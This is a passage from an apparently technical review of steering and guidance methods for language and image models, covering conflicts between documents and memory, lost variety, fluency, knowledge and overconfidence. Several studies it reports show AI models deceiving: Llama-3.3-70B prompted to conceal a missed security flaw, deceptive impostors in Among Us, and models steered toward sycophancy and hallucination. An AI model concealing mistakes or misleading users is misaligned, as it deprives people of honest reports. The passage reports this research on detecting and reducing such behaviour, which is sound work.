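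Factual gains don't fully explain the loss. TruthX had both the largest gain on TruthfulQA and the largest loss on MQuAKE, but ITI lost almost 17 points on MQuAKE and gained practically nothing on TruthfulQA.

More worked examples raised every method's accuracy, but DoLa and ITI with ten examples were still less accurate than the unmodified model with three. Asking the 7B model to reason step by step helped slightly when it was unmodified but hurt under each of the four interventions. Bi and colleagues suggest that the modified model might recall an old fact at each additional reasoning step.

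Methods other than inference-time guidance also cause this damage. When Bi and colleagues had the 7B model recite relevant passages from memory before answering, its accuracy with three examples fell to 48.8%. Three retraining methods lowered it to between 40.6% and 50.2%.

### Why the remembered answer wins

Accuracy might fall because the interventions made the model worse at reasoning or at following a format, rather than because it went back to its memory. Bi and colleagues sort the failures into three types: ignoring the edit, denying it, and departing from the format of the worked examples. Format failures might have little to do with whether the model relied on the edit or on its memory. Asking the same questions with true facts in place of the edits would be a useful control, but the main experiments don't include one.

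To find out where the probability went, the paper compared the new answer with the remembered one on 2,000 questions, using the first token where the two differ. If the edit implies "United States" and the model remembers "United Kingdom", for example, the comparison is between "States" and "Kingdom". In the unmodified 7B model, the new answer led by 33.6 on average. With DoLa, induced contrast and ITI, the lead shrank to between 7.7 and 23.9, and with TruthX the remembered answer led by 7.6. The paper calls these figures both logits and probabilities. They are almost certainly percentage points of probability, since a lead of 33.6 logits would amount to near certainty.

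The new answer's lead shrank because the new answer became less likely and the remembered one more likely. This counts against a general loss of ability as the whole explanation, because worse reasoning alone would not favour the remembered answer in particular.

*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support from tests of DoLa on the same 7B model. DoLa raised accuracy from 32.5% to 33.5% on Natural Questions, where the passages are genuine, but lowered it from 26.3% to 21.4% on NQ-Swap, where the passages are altered. This loss is much smaller than the one on MQuAKE, but it occurred on questions that need no chain of reasoning.

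Bi and colleagues say little about why each method favours memory, but the designs suggest possible reasons. DoLa boosts predictions that change in the late layers. Predictions of recalled facts tend to change more there than predictions of copied words, so DoLa may boost a recalled fact more than one the model has just read. ITI computes its direction from true and false statements about the world. An edit such as "The official language of the US is German" is false, so steering the model away from falsehood could well steer it away from the edit.

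Bi and colleagues also found that adding the edits to the prompt changed the activations for the new answers a great deal in the unmodified model and much less with ITI or TruthX. This fits the same account, but the comparison uses a two-dimensional projection that doesn't preserve distances reliably.

### Steering toward the document

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, pushed in the other direction. They steered models to believe a passage that contradicted their memory, then checked what else had changed. An intervention has specificity if it changes only the property it targets, and they distinguish three kinds:

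- **General specificity** means that unrelated abilities survive. They measured fluency, MMLU and school mathematics.
- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour survives when it should. Here, that is answering correctly from memory when the prompt contains no document.
- **Robust specificity** means that the related behaviour also survives under unusual or adversarial conditions. Here, that is answering correctly from memory when the prompt contains an irrelevant document.

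Of the twelve earlier steering papers in their review, two checked control specificity at least in part, and none checked robust specificity.

They computed steering directions from 256 examples in NQ-Swap. Positive examples pair a question and an altered passage with the name in the passage, while negative examples pair the same input with the original name. To protect the model's memory, they added positive examples that have no passage and the original answer. They then compared five ways of computing the direction, among them the difference of means and a probe's direction, on 500 test questions. The table gives accuracy without steering and then the range across the five methods, in percent:

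| | Follows the altered passage | Correct with no document | Correct with an irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 → 52–57 | 49 → 43–52 | 46 → 21–25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55 → 76–82 | 42 → 39–47 | 25 → 1–8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52 → 60–67 | 32 → 25–32 | 22 → 4–8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55 → 63–69 | 18 → 14–20 | 14 → 1–4 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the use of updated facts by 17 to 22 points and barely changed most of the answers the model gave without a document. When the model was given an irrelevant document, steering lowered its accuracy by 21 to 25 points, or about half. The other three models lost most of their correct answers in that condition. Steering mostly preserved general abilities, although one method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score by 27 points. Goyal and Daumé found a similar lack of robustness when they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests.

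Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the documents are irrelevant. Suppose every document either corrects the model's memory or is irrelevant to the question. With the difference of means, Llama-3.1-8B gains 17 points on documents that correct it and loses 21 on irrelevant ones, so steering helps overall only if fewer than 45% of the documents are irrelevant (17 divided by 38). For the other four methods the limit is between 40% and 48%. For Qwen it is between 52% and 56%. A good search system would keep the share of irrelevant documents below these limits, but a poor one might not, and the share might also exceed them when a question has no good source.

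### Who won in 1994?

One of their examples shows how the failure comes about. The question is who won the NCAA basketball championship, the main US college tournament, in 1994. The right answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks, and each question comes in several versions:

| Document in the prompt | Answer that counts as correct |
|---|---|
| None | Arkansas |
| "The Duke Blue Devils won … in 1994" | Duke |
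| "The Kentucky Wildcats won the 1996 … championship" | Arkansas |

Suppose the unsteered model remembers Arkansas and answers Arkansas in all three cases. It fails only when the document names Duke. Steering is supposed to fix this by moving the activations from the state associated with the remembered name toward the one for the name in the document.

But in every training example with a passage, the name in the passage was the right answer. The examples are therefore consistent with both "use the passage if it answers the question" and "use the name in the passage". The extra examples without a passage don't help, because they offer no other name to copy. When the Kentucky document appears, a vector that encodes the second, cruder rule pushes the model toward Kentucky, even though the document is about another year.

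We can't tell from the scores whether this happened each time. Goyal and Daumé counted how often the model gave the original answer, so a refusal or an unrelated name would lower the score as much as "Kentucky" would. They also wrote the irrelevant documents on a closely related topic, which makes them harder to dismiss than a random page.

As in the Paige O'Hara example, the model gets credit for following a false document, since Duke lost the 1994 final to Arkansas. It also gets credit for ignoring the Kentucky document, which is true.

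### A push that can't tell good documents from bad

DoLa, ITI and TruthX make a model rely more on what it learned in training, while the steering vectors from Goyal and Daumé make it rely more on the document it is given. None of these methods provides a way to judge which source deserves more trust on a given question.

An intervention that adds the same amount to the logit of the document's answer on every question changes the model's answer only where the model slightly preferred its memory. Suppose this happens on 20 questions out of 100. If the document is right on 18 of them and memory on the other two, the model gains 16 correct answers. If the document is right on only five and memory on 15, the model loses 10. The same intervention can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the documents. The push toward "yes" on POPE helped or hurt in much the same way.

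*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) reports some evidence that a single direction in a model's activations may govern whether it follows the context or its prior knowledge. The two intentions corresponded to distinct values along that direction only in models that were good at switching between them. A developer could use such a direction to set the balance, but would still have to decide where to set it for each document.

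The two experiments can't show whether the interventions distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, because each test fixes in advance which source is right. The edit is always right on MQuAKE, and the model's memory is always right when the document is irrelevant. If a method followed good documents and rejected bad ones, its ability to reject bad ones would not raise its MQuAKE score.

The edits are also strange enough that doubting them is often reasonable. In an appendix, Bi and colleagues list answers they count as unfaithful. One prompt states that the author of *Hamlet* is Gabriel García Márquez and asks which country the author belongs to, and the model answers England. Another implies that the baseball player Bryce Harper plays shinty and that shinty comes from Canada, and the model names the United States as the home of his sport. These answers do fail the test, since its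 worked examples make clear that the model should accept the edits. But a model that rejects García Márquez as the author of *Hamlet* might still accept a new refund policy, which is far more plausible and contradicts nothing the model has firmly memorized.

Falling back on memory doesn't guarantee a true answer either. One question asked for the birthplace of the performer who played Nardole in *Doctor Who*, with an edit naming Madonna as the performer. The model instead recalled that Peter Capaldi played the part and was born in London. Both claims are false, since Matt Lucas played Nardole and Capaldi was born in Glasgow. The final answer, London, is right only because Lucas was born there.

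The models are also small by current standards. Bi and colleagues used two Llama 2 models from 2023, and Goyal and Daumé tested nothing above 8B parameters. A stronger model might weigh documents better before any intervention, in which case steering it by a constant amount would help less and could do more damage.

### Can one method do both?

Several methods that adjust the steering from token to token improve on one kind of question without doing worse on another, so the balance is not all that matters.

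Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, modified context-aware decoding so that its strength rises with the disagreement between the predictions with and without the document. (This is neither of the Wangs mentioned earlier.) They tested it on 500 questions whose passages they had altered to agree with Llama-3-70B's own answers, as well as on NQ-Swap:

| Llama-3-70B | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
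|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

Ordinary context-aware decoding lost 24 points on questions where the two sources agreed. Trusting the wrong source can't explain this loss, since both gave the same answer. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of damage on ordinary passages. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a model using context-aware decoding was asked how many steps the CN Tower has and answered with the time of the fastest climb.

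AdaCAD avoided most of this damage while keeping an 11-point gain on contradictory passages, so it improves on a push of fixed strength. Wang and colleagues report higher averages than greedy decoding on all four models they tested, but nearly all of that advantage comes from NQ-Swap, where AdaCAD gained 10 to 15 points. Averaged over the other five question sets, it differed from greedy decoding by −0.3 to +0.7 points.

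These results also don't show that AdaCAD can judge whether a document is accurate. Both columns of the table count the name in the passage as correct, even when the researchers had copied it from the model's own false answer. A method can therefore do well on both by following passages more carefully, without ever having to reject one.

The same goes for CoDe, which Yang and colleagues propose. It mixes the model's predictions made with and without the document, and favours tokens that resemble the document. On Llama-2-7B-chat, it raised accuracy from 32.5% to 34.5% on genuine passages and from 26.3% to 31.6% on altered ones. Plain context-aware decoding did about as well, at 34.0% and 31.9%. On both sets, the model should follow the passage. The paper's title also refers to a different trade-off, between staying faithful to a source and writing a natural, varied reply.

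A harder test has to include documents that the model should disregard. Sui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ECD*, ran one. Their method moves between the prediction from memory and the prediction from the document, and gives more weight to whichever has less uncertainty. They tested it with passages known to contain the answer, and with the tenth-ranked search result as an irrelevant passage:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TriviaQA, good passage | TriviaQA, irrelevant passage | Natural Questions, good passage | Natural Questions, irrelevant passage |
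|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 84.3% | 37.6% | 62.5% | 22.4% |
| Context-aware decoding | 73.3% | 25.7% | 57.8% | 24.5% |
| ECD | 85.4% | 62.3% | 62.2% | 45.2% |

With no document, the model scored 61.6% on TriviaQA. An irrelevant passage lowered that score by 24 points under greedy decoding but did not lower it with ECD. Goyal and Daumé found this failure in their steered models, and here ECD largely prevented it. Good passages remained as useful as before.

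Sui and colleagues also tested six fixed balances between pure memory and ordinary use of the document, this time with the top-ranked search result. ECD beat the best fixed setting on all four question sets, by 0.9 to 5.3 points, so its gain came from using information about the particular question rather than from finding a better overall balance.

With an irrelevant passage, ECD scored 45.2% on Natural Questions, well above the 36.5% that the model scored with no passage. This is hard to explain, because a truly irrelevant passage can't supply missing answers. Perhaps some of the tenth-ranked results did contain the answer, or perhaps the prompt without a passage led to more answers in the wrong form, which would fail exact-match scoring. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than its direction.

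ECD did not solve the problem of contradictory documents. On NQ-Swap, it only matched greedy decoding and scored below context-aware decoding. This follows from its design, because its weighting can reduce a document's influence on the model's prediction but can't increase it beyond the level in ordinary decoding.

A model's uncertainty is a reasonable guide to whether a document helps with a question, because an irrelevant passage often leaves the model unsure of the answer. It is a much poorer guide to whether the document is true. If a model has firmly memorized that Arkansas won a game and is given a document clearly stating that Duke won, its predictions with and without the document will both be confident, so they don't show whether the document corrects a mistake or introduces one.

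## What happens to variety, fluency, knowledge and confidence?

In image generators, strong guidance makes pictures more alike and their colours garish. Steering a language model can damage text in similar ways. Answers become more alike, sentences repeat or drift off the question, and the model gets facts wrong that it would otherwise get right. Only some of this damage has the same cause as the damage to images.

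### Answers that grow alike

The most detailed evidence on variety comes from steering models toward bad behaviour. Developers who train detectors for false or toxic text need many examples of it, and well-behaved models rarely produce any. To generate such examples, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered two OLMo-2 models (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) toward hallucination, unfaithfulness to a document, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity. For each behaviour they tried four ways of computing the steering vector and ten strengths, and generated one answer of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts.

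They measured variety within single answers using MTLD, the average length a text reaches before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. To measure variety across the whole set, they compressed all the answers together, since repetitive text compresses to a smaller size, and also counted distinct four-word sequences. As steering strength rose, the compression measure of variety fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour, with correlations as strong as −0.93, but rose for sycophancy on the smaller model. Variety within single answers fell less clearly, and hardly at all for unfaithfulness and toxicity. These correlations measure how steadily variety fell, not the size of the drop.

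This resembles the corgis that all rode bicycles, but those pictures all came from one prompt. Here each answer responds to a different prompt, so the drop means that answers to different questions came to share more of their wording. Adding a constant vector could cause this. Suppose the activations for two questions have length 10 and point at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding the same vector of length 10 to both, at right angles to each, raises the similarity to 0.5. With a vector of length 30, it rises to 0.9. The difference between the questions then makes up a smaller share of what the later layers receive. The study doesn't test this explanation, and nothing in the theory of image guidance corresponds to it, so the resemblance between steering and image guidance is only superficial here.

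*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) uses steering to make a model's outputs differ more, so steering doesn't have to reduce variety.

Contrastive methods are closer to the image case because, when they use the image formula, they draw each token from the tilted distribution. Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance for text lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution, so fewer tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, much as fewer of the dog pictures showed a distant lawn.

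Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether the steered text was still useful for training detectors. They compared detectors trained on it with detectors trained on examples obtained by prompting the model to misbehave. In the main experiment, steering produced the better detector in 29 of 112 runs, of which 19 were for unfaithfulness and none for toxicity. It also did so in 12 of another 24 runs that steered only one layer, for a total of 41 of 136, or 30%.

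Steering too strongly could ruin the data. With a plain difference-of-means vector for hallucination, the detector's AUC (the chance that it ranks a bad answer above a good one) fell from 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 to 0.645 at 1.0. Prompting gave 0.989. The text also became less coherent, so lost variety may not be the main reason for the drop. For unfaithfulness, coherence alone predicted detector quality fairly well, with a correlation of 0.60. Scores that combined coherence with variety and steering success reached a correlation of at most 0.27.

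These results all concern vectors that make models less truthful, and a truthfulness vector could have different effects. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) provides some direct evidence on DoLa, comparing decoding methods on three chat models. On translation, DoLa lowered the share of distinct words in the output from 0.78 to 0.72 for a Llama 2 model and from 0.77 to 0.68 for a Llama 3 model, but left it unchanged for Zephyr. This fits the tendency to repeat sentences that Chuang and colleagues noticed when they developed DoLa, although longer outputs also repeat more words. The corgi experiment measured how much several answers to the same prompt differ, but none of these studies measures that for DoLa or ITI.

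### Text that loses the thread

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about fluency when steering toward honesty. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to conceal a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and then steered it back toward honesty. Honesty here means admitting what happened, which is related to factuality but doesn't require knowing more about the world. In a second experiment, the system prompt made the model dismissive toward distressed users, and the researchers steered it toward compassion.

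They measured how natural the steered text was by its cross-entropy under the unsteered model with a well-behaved system prompt. Cross-entropy is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the unsteered model gives each token. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so unnatural text scores high.

Uniform steering, which adds the same vector at every token, raised cross-entropy for honesty at the higher strengths, while reply length stayed stable. For compassion, cross-entropy was lowest near 2, the strength the researchers chose as best, but replies grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once the strength reached 4. The 1,024-token limit probably cut off many of those replies. Uniform steering didn't lengthen replies on a second model, Qwen3.6-27B.

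Cross-entropy can miss repetition. The researchers computed it on only the first 50 tokens, and repeated text is easy for a model to predict, so repetition can even lower the score. Over ten-turn conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with uniform compassion steering but stayed below 5% with honesty steering.

Steering reduced fluency only modestly at the chosen settings. Uniform honesty steering raised the honesty score from 24 to 75 out of 100, while coherence, as rated by a judge model, fell from 94 to 89. The drop was small partly because Herbster and colleagues only considered settings that kept at least 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence.

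Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, report much larger losses. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deceiving the user, and compared the results with prompting a model to behave that way. A judge model scored the steered answers at 44.0 for relevance to the question, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Coherence was 49.3, against about 88. These averages cover all trials, at steering strengths from 1 to 20. Relevance and coherence fell steadily as strength rose and approached zero at the top of the range, so the averages overstate the loss at a well-chosen strength. The behaviour was strongest at low to moderate strengths and then weakened, so the highest strengths had no advantage for most behaviours.

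Strong steering can improve some measures while making the text worse. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 almost always moved the logits in the intended direction, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic. Sanchez and colleagues found that when a model solved mathematics problems step by step, strong text guidance produced more answers in the required format but fewer correct ones. In image generation, an oversaturated picture can likewise match its prompt slightly better than a natural one.

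The causes are harder to compare. Sadat and colleagues traced oversaturation in pictures to one part of the guidance update, but none of these text studies identifies an equivalent. Uniform steering somewhat resembles Song and Lai's account, in which small pushes in the same direction accumulate, because it pushes the same way at every token and each steered token becomes part of the input for the next. This could explain why repetition grows over a conversation, but for now the similarity between oversaturated pictures and rambling text is mainly superficial.

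### Facts out of reach

Researchers often check fluency or knowledge, but seldom both. Of the twelve steering papers in the review by Goyal and Daumé, five checked whether the text stayed coherent, three checked accuracy on general tests and four checked neither.

An early study shows why knowledge needs its own check. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted the small model Phi-3 Mini to refuse more harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, and then held one of them at a high value during generation. On one set of unsafe prompts, this raised refusals from 58% to 91% at a value of 10,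 and to 96% at 12. The table shows what happened to accuracy on tests unrelated to refusal:

| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| Refusal feature at 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Refusal feature at 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the model's answers to the test questions, so refusals don't explain its poor results. On MMLU, it chose option C far more often than any other. The model still had the facts in its weights but no longer used them reliably.

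Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy instead of one for refusal could lower scores even more, and it led the model to wrongly credit Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Refusal steering also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0% to 59.1%.

Honesty steering can have the same side effect. Llama-3.3-70B scored 82.2% on MMLU without steering, and Herbster and colleagues found that uniform steering lowered this by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. They also tested two selective methods that leave a token alone if its activation already looks honest. One lowered the score by only 3 points, to 78.9%, but the other lowered it by 16, to 65.8%. They explain that this model's activations for ordinary exam questions often fall on the dishonest side of the threshold, so the method steers them too.

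Herbster and colleagues also tested steering in the game *Among Us*, where a few impostors win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the method that lost 16 points on MMLU, and to 80% with the other method. Herbster and colleagues attribute these gains to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces ability. The first method's MMLU loss contradicts this, so some of its impostors may have lost because they played worse.

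Steering doesn't always cause large losses. Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow a document, and the models mostly retained their general knowledge. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), steering raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on common-sense and mathematics questions over a wide range of strengths, and accuracy began to decline only at the highest strength tested.

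Steering is also better at changing how a model answers than at supplying facts. In Bas and Novak's experiments, it slightly outdid prompting on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but fell far behind on imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). They suggest that a vector can shift a model's manner but can't supply the biographical detail needed for a good imitation. Hallucination was among the easiest behaviours to increase, and steering scored more than 60 points above prompting on it. But they steered toward hallucination, so this doesn't show how much knowledge a model would lose if steered away from it.

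Contrastive methods can lose facts for a different reason, which they share with image guidance. When Sanchez and colleagues applied text guidance at γ = 1.5, accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell for all four LLaMA models, from 56.0% to 52.7% for the smallest and from 73.3% to 71.8% for the largest. They nevertheless describe the gains from guidance as consistent on all but two of their standard tests, and TriviaQA is not one of the two. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smallest model improved from 73.6% to 81.3%.

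The tilted distribution may explain why. Suppose a model is asked where someone was born, and it gives London, the right answer, a probability of 0.5 and Ljubljana 0.3. Without the question, London has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and Ljubljana 1 in 100,000, because London comes up more often. The question therefore makes London 500 times as likely and Ljubljana 30,000 times as likely. At γ = 1.5, guidance multiplies each probability by the square root of that ratio, which gives London a weight of 11 and Ljubljana 52, so the answer changes to Ljubljana. Guidance favours the rarer name because the question raises its probability more, much as image guidance favours unmistakable examples of the prompt. On LAMBADA, the passage often contains the missing word, so relying more on the prompt helps. This can't be the full explanation, because the LLaMA models also lost one to three points on BoolQ,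 where a passage accompanies each question.

### More certain, no better informed

Guidance can also make a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Suppose a well-calibrated model chooses between two answers, gives one a probability of 70%, and that answer is right on 70% of such questions. If the worse prediction is an even split, guidance at w = 1 squares the odds of 7 to 3, which raises the model's confidence to 84%. At w = 3, its confidence is 97%. The same answer still ranks first, so accuracy under greedy decoding stays at 70%. Under sampling, accuracy rises from 58% without guidance to 69% at w = 3, because the model picks the more likely answer more often, but it can't exceed 70%.

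When the model is given a document, the ratio measures how strongly that document supports each answer. The prediction with the document already includes this evidence, so multiplying by the ratio again at w = 1 mistakenly counts it twice, like treating a second copy of a newspaper as a second source. The model would be right to become more certain if another, independent document agreed, but it has only one.

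The effect depends on the worse prediction. If that prediction also gives the favourite 70%, guidance changes nothing, but if it gives 80%, the guided model's confidence in the favourite falls to 58%. Guidance improves the answer only when it replaces the top-ranked answer with a correct one.

The effect on confidence is the closest parallel to image generation, because the mathematics is the same. Raising the ratio to a power concentrates probability on fewer outcomes, which makes a set of images look less varied and a single answer seem more confident.

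Hashimoto and colleagues measured confidence under actual truthfulness methods. They computed the average entropy of the next-token distributions in each answer, then tested how well it separated good answers from bad ones. Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR), comes from discarding the most uncertain answers first and tracking the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100. These are the results on TriviaQA:

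| | Entropy: greedy | Entropy: DoLa | Entropy: contrastive decoding | PRR: greedy | PRR: DoLa | PRR: contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-RLHF | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 20.3 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.44 | 0.26 | – | 53.8 | 52.0 | – |

DoLa cut entropy by 40% to 60%, but its confidence was no better at identifying good answers. Averaged over all the tasks, which also include summaries, translation and programming, PRR on the three models fell from 18.9 to 14.7, from 22.4 to 18.0 and from 26.8 to 25.4. (The first pair is recalculated from the task scores, which don't match the paper's printed average.) When the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the whole answer instead of entropy, DoLa did worse than greedy decoding on the two Llama models and slightly better on Zephyr.

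They attribute the lower entropy to DoLa's emphasis on factual tokens. The plausibility constraint probably contributes too, because removing unlikely tokens lowers entropy even before any contrast. Image samplers have no such constraint, so they don't show this part of the effect.

Contrastive decoding didn't lower entropy on TriviaQA. This is consistent with the argument about powers, because the original version scores tokens only by the difference between expert and amateur. If both models give one token 80% and another 20%, both tokens score zero and become equally likely. This can erase confidence that the two models rightly share, which may be why PRR for Llama 2 fell by half on TriviaQA. On translation, PRR rose from 31 to 58 with Llama 2 but fell from 60 to 42 with Llama 3. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to how sensitive the method is to the pairing of expert and amateur.

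PRR depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it would not change if a method raised every answer's confidence by the same amount. A calibration test would detect the increase because it compares confidence with how often the model is right. The comparison also leaves out activation steering and context-aware decoding, so it can't show whether they make a model overconfident. Overconfidence matters in any system that passes a question to a person when the model's confidence falls below a set level. If DoLa halves the entropy and the developer keeps the old threshold, the system will accept wrong answers that it used to pass to a person.

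## Can the side effects be reduced?

Weaker steering reduces the side effects but also some of the benefit. Researchers have tried to improve this tradeoff by changing when steering is applied, which part of the adjustment is kept, how strong it is for each input, and which outputs it makes more likely.

Some of these remedies might only have the same effect as turning guidance down. Suppose ordinary guidance scores 60 for matching the prompt and 70 for variety at one strength, and 50 and 80 at a lower strength. A remedy that scores 50 and 80 does no better than lowering the strength, while one that scores 60 and 80 improves the trade-off. To tell the difference, a researcher has to run ordinary guidance at several strengths.

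### Guiding only some of the time

Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, guided image generators only at middle noise levels and used the plain conditional prediction (γ = 1) at all other levels. They found that guidance is harmful in the early, noisy steps and largely unnecessary in the last ones. In a one-dimensional example with perfect predictions, guiding every step at γ = 6 almost eliminated one of two clusters, and switching guidance off in the early steps restored it.

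They searched for the settings that gave each method its best FID on ImageNet:

| | FID, every step guided | Best γ | FID, middle steps only | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.4 | 1.68 | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.2 | 1.40 | 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 1.5 | 2.40 | 2.5 |

Since ordinary guidance was already at its best strength, turning it down would not have closed the gap. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also varied γ from 1 to 4 and plotted precision against recall. Limiting the interval raised recall and hardly changed precision, so it improved the trade-off between the two. The interval adds two settings to tune, but the gain appeared on all three models. The effect on colour is less certain, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues show example pictures with less saturation, but Sadat and colleagues report that pictures made this way are still oversaturated at high guidance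 strengths.

Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, explain why the early, high-noise steps cause the damage. They showed that to reach the tilted distribution, a sampler would have to follow the usual guided direction plus a second term that spreads the samples out. Ordinary guidance omits this term. They proved that the term vanishes as the noise goes to zero, so omitting it matters most at high noise.

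In their bell-curve example, the data have variance 1 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and γ = 5. With added noise of variance 1, the samples should have variance 1.17, but guidance steers them toward 0.75. With noise of variance 0.01, the correct variance is 0.177 and guidance steers them toward 0.171, which is almost right. They propose generating a picture with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adding a small amount of noise and removing it with strong guidance. They report better results than ordinary guidance on ImageNet pictures and on audio generated from text.

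A language model has no noise levels, but a developer can choose which prompts to steer. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, built a gate for this into their steering method, COBRAS. The method pulls each activation toward nearby activations from true TruthfulQA answers and away from nearby ones from false answers. The gate looks at the last token of the prompt and finds r, the share of TruthfulQA prompts whose activations lie closer to the stored answers than this one does. It then multiplies the steering strength by

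g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

where p is a setting. With p = 0.8, a prompt at r = 0.7 gets full steering, one at r = 0.9 gets half, and one that lies further out than every TruthfulQA prompt gets none.

They also made a simpler gate, based on the distance to stored false answers, that works with other steering methods. Each cell in the table gives LLaMA-3.1-8B's score in percent, first without the gate and then with it. SphericalSteer rotates activations toward the truthful direction, and ODESteer moves them in several small steps.

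| | TruthfulQA: true and informative | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| Constant vector | 61.0 → 58.6 | 15.8 → 48.9 | 59.8 → 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 → 58.2 | 20.4 → 49.5 | 60.4 → 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 → 61.7 | 1.0 → 47.3 | 45.5 → 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 → 63.6 | 1.3 → 47.7 | 48.5 → 61.6 |

Without a gate, two methods of steering toward truthfulness nearly eliminated a language model's ability to do school mathematics. Adding the gate restored that ability but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 2 to 5 points. The gate did this by switching steering off. In another run, COBRAS's own gate kept an average of 7% of the steering strength on GSM8K and almost none on MMLU. A program that only checked whether a question came from TruthfulQA would do as well in this table. The other two tests are also easy to recognise, because their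 prompts contain worked examples in a different format.

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are harder cases for the gate because their prompts use the same instruction as TruthfulQA. On Natural Questions, COBRAS's gate kept half the steering strength at p = 0.7, and accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.6%. At p = 0.9, accuracy fell to 60.3%. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.8% at p = 0.7 and to 84.5% at p = 0.9. The gate limited the loss of accuracy, but steering did not improve this model's accuracy on either dataset at any gate setting.

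A gate probably improves the trade-off for a mixture of prompts, because it can steer some fully and leave others alone. On TruthfulQA, it only weakens the steering. Without the gate, COBRAS raised LLaMA's share of true answers from 45.1% to 82.8% and lowered its share of informative ones from 97.6% to 84.9%. Dalili and colleagues report only the joint score for gated runs, so the gate's effect on informativeness alone is unclear. They did not test how the steered model uses documents, and they measured fluency only when steering away from toxic text.

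The gates also need tuning for each model. With the setting that worked on LLaMA, the simpler gate gave Mistral-7B a joint score of 42.7%, compared with 36.9% without steering and 66.4% with ungated COBRAS. Loosening the gate slightly on LLaMA cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%.

### Keeping part of the push

Adaptive projected guidance changes the direction of the push by shrinking the part parallel to the picture, which Sadat and colleagues blamed for oversaturation. Write D for the estimate of the clean picture given the prompt, and Δ for that estimate minus the one without the prompt. The calculation is:

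Δ_parallel = [(Δ · D) / (D · D)] × D

Δ_perpendicular = Δ − Δ_parallel

guided = D + (γ − 1) × (Δ_perpendicular + η × Δ_parallel)

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary guidance, and setting it near 0 removes most of the parallel part. For example, suppose a picture has only two pixels, with D = (3, 4) and Δ = (1, 2). The parallel part of Δ is then (1.32, 1.76) and the perpendicular part is (−0.32, 0.24). At γ = 5, ordinary guidance gives (7, 12), which is nearly three times as long as D. With η = 0, the result is (1.72, 4.96), which is 5% longer than D.

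The full method also caps the length of Δ at each step and subtracts a fraction of earlier updates, so that pushes in the same direction don't pile up. This table compares it with ordinary guidance at the same γ:

| | γ | FID | Precision | Recall | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
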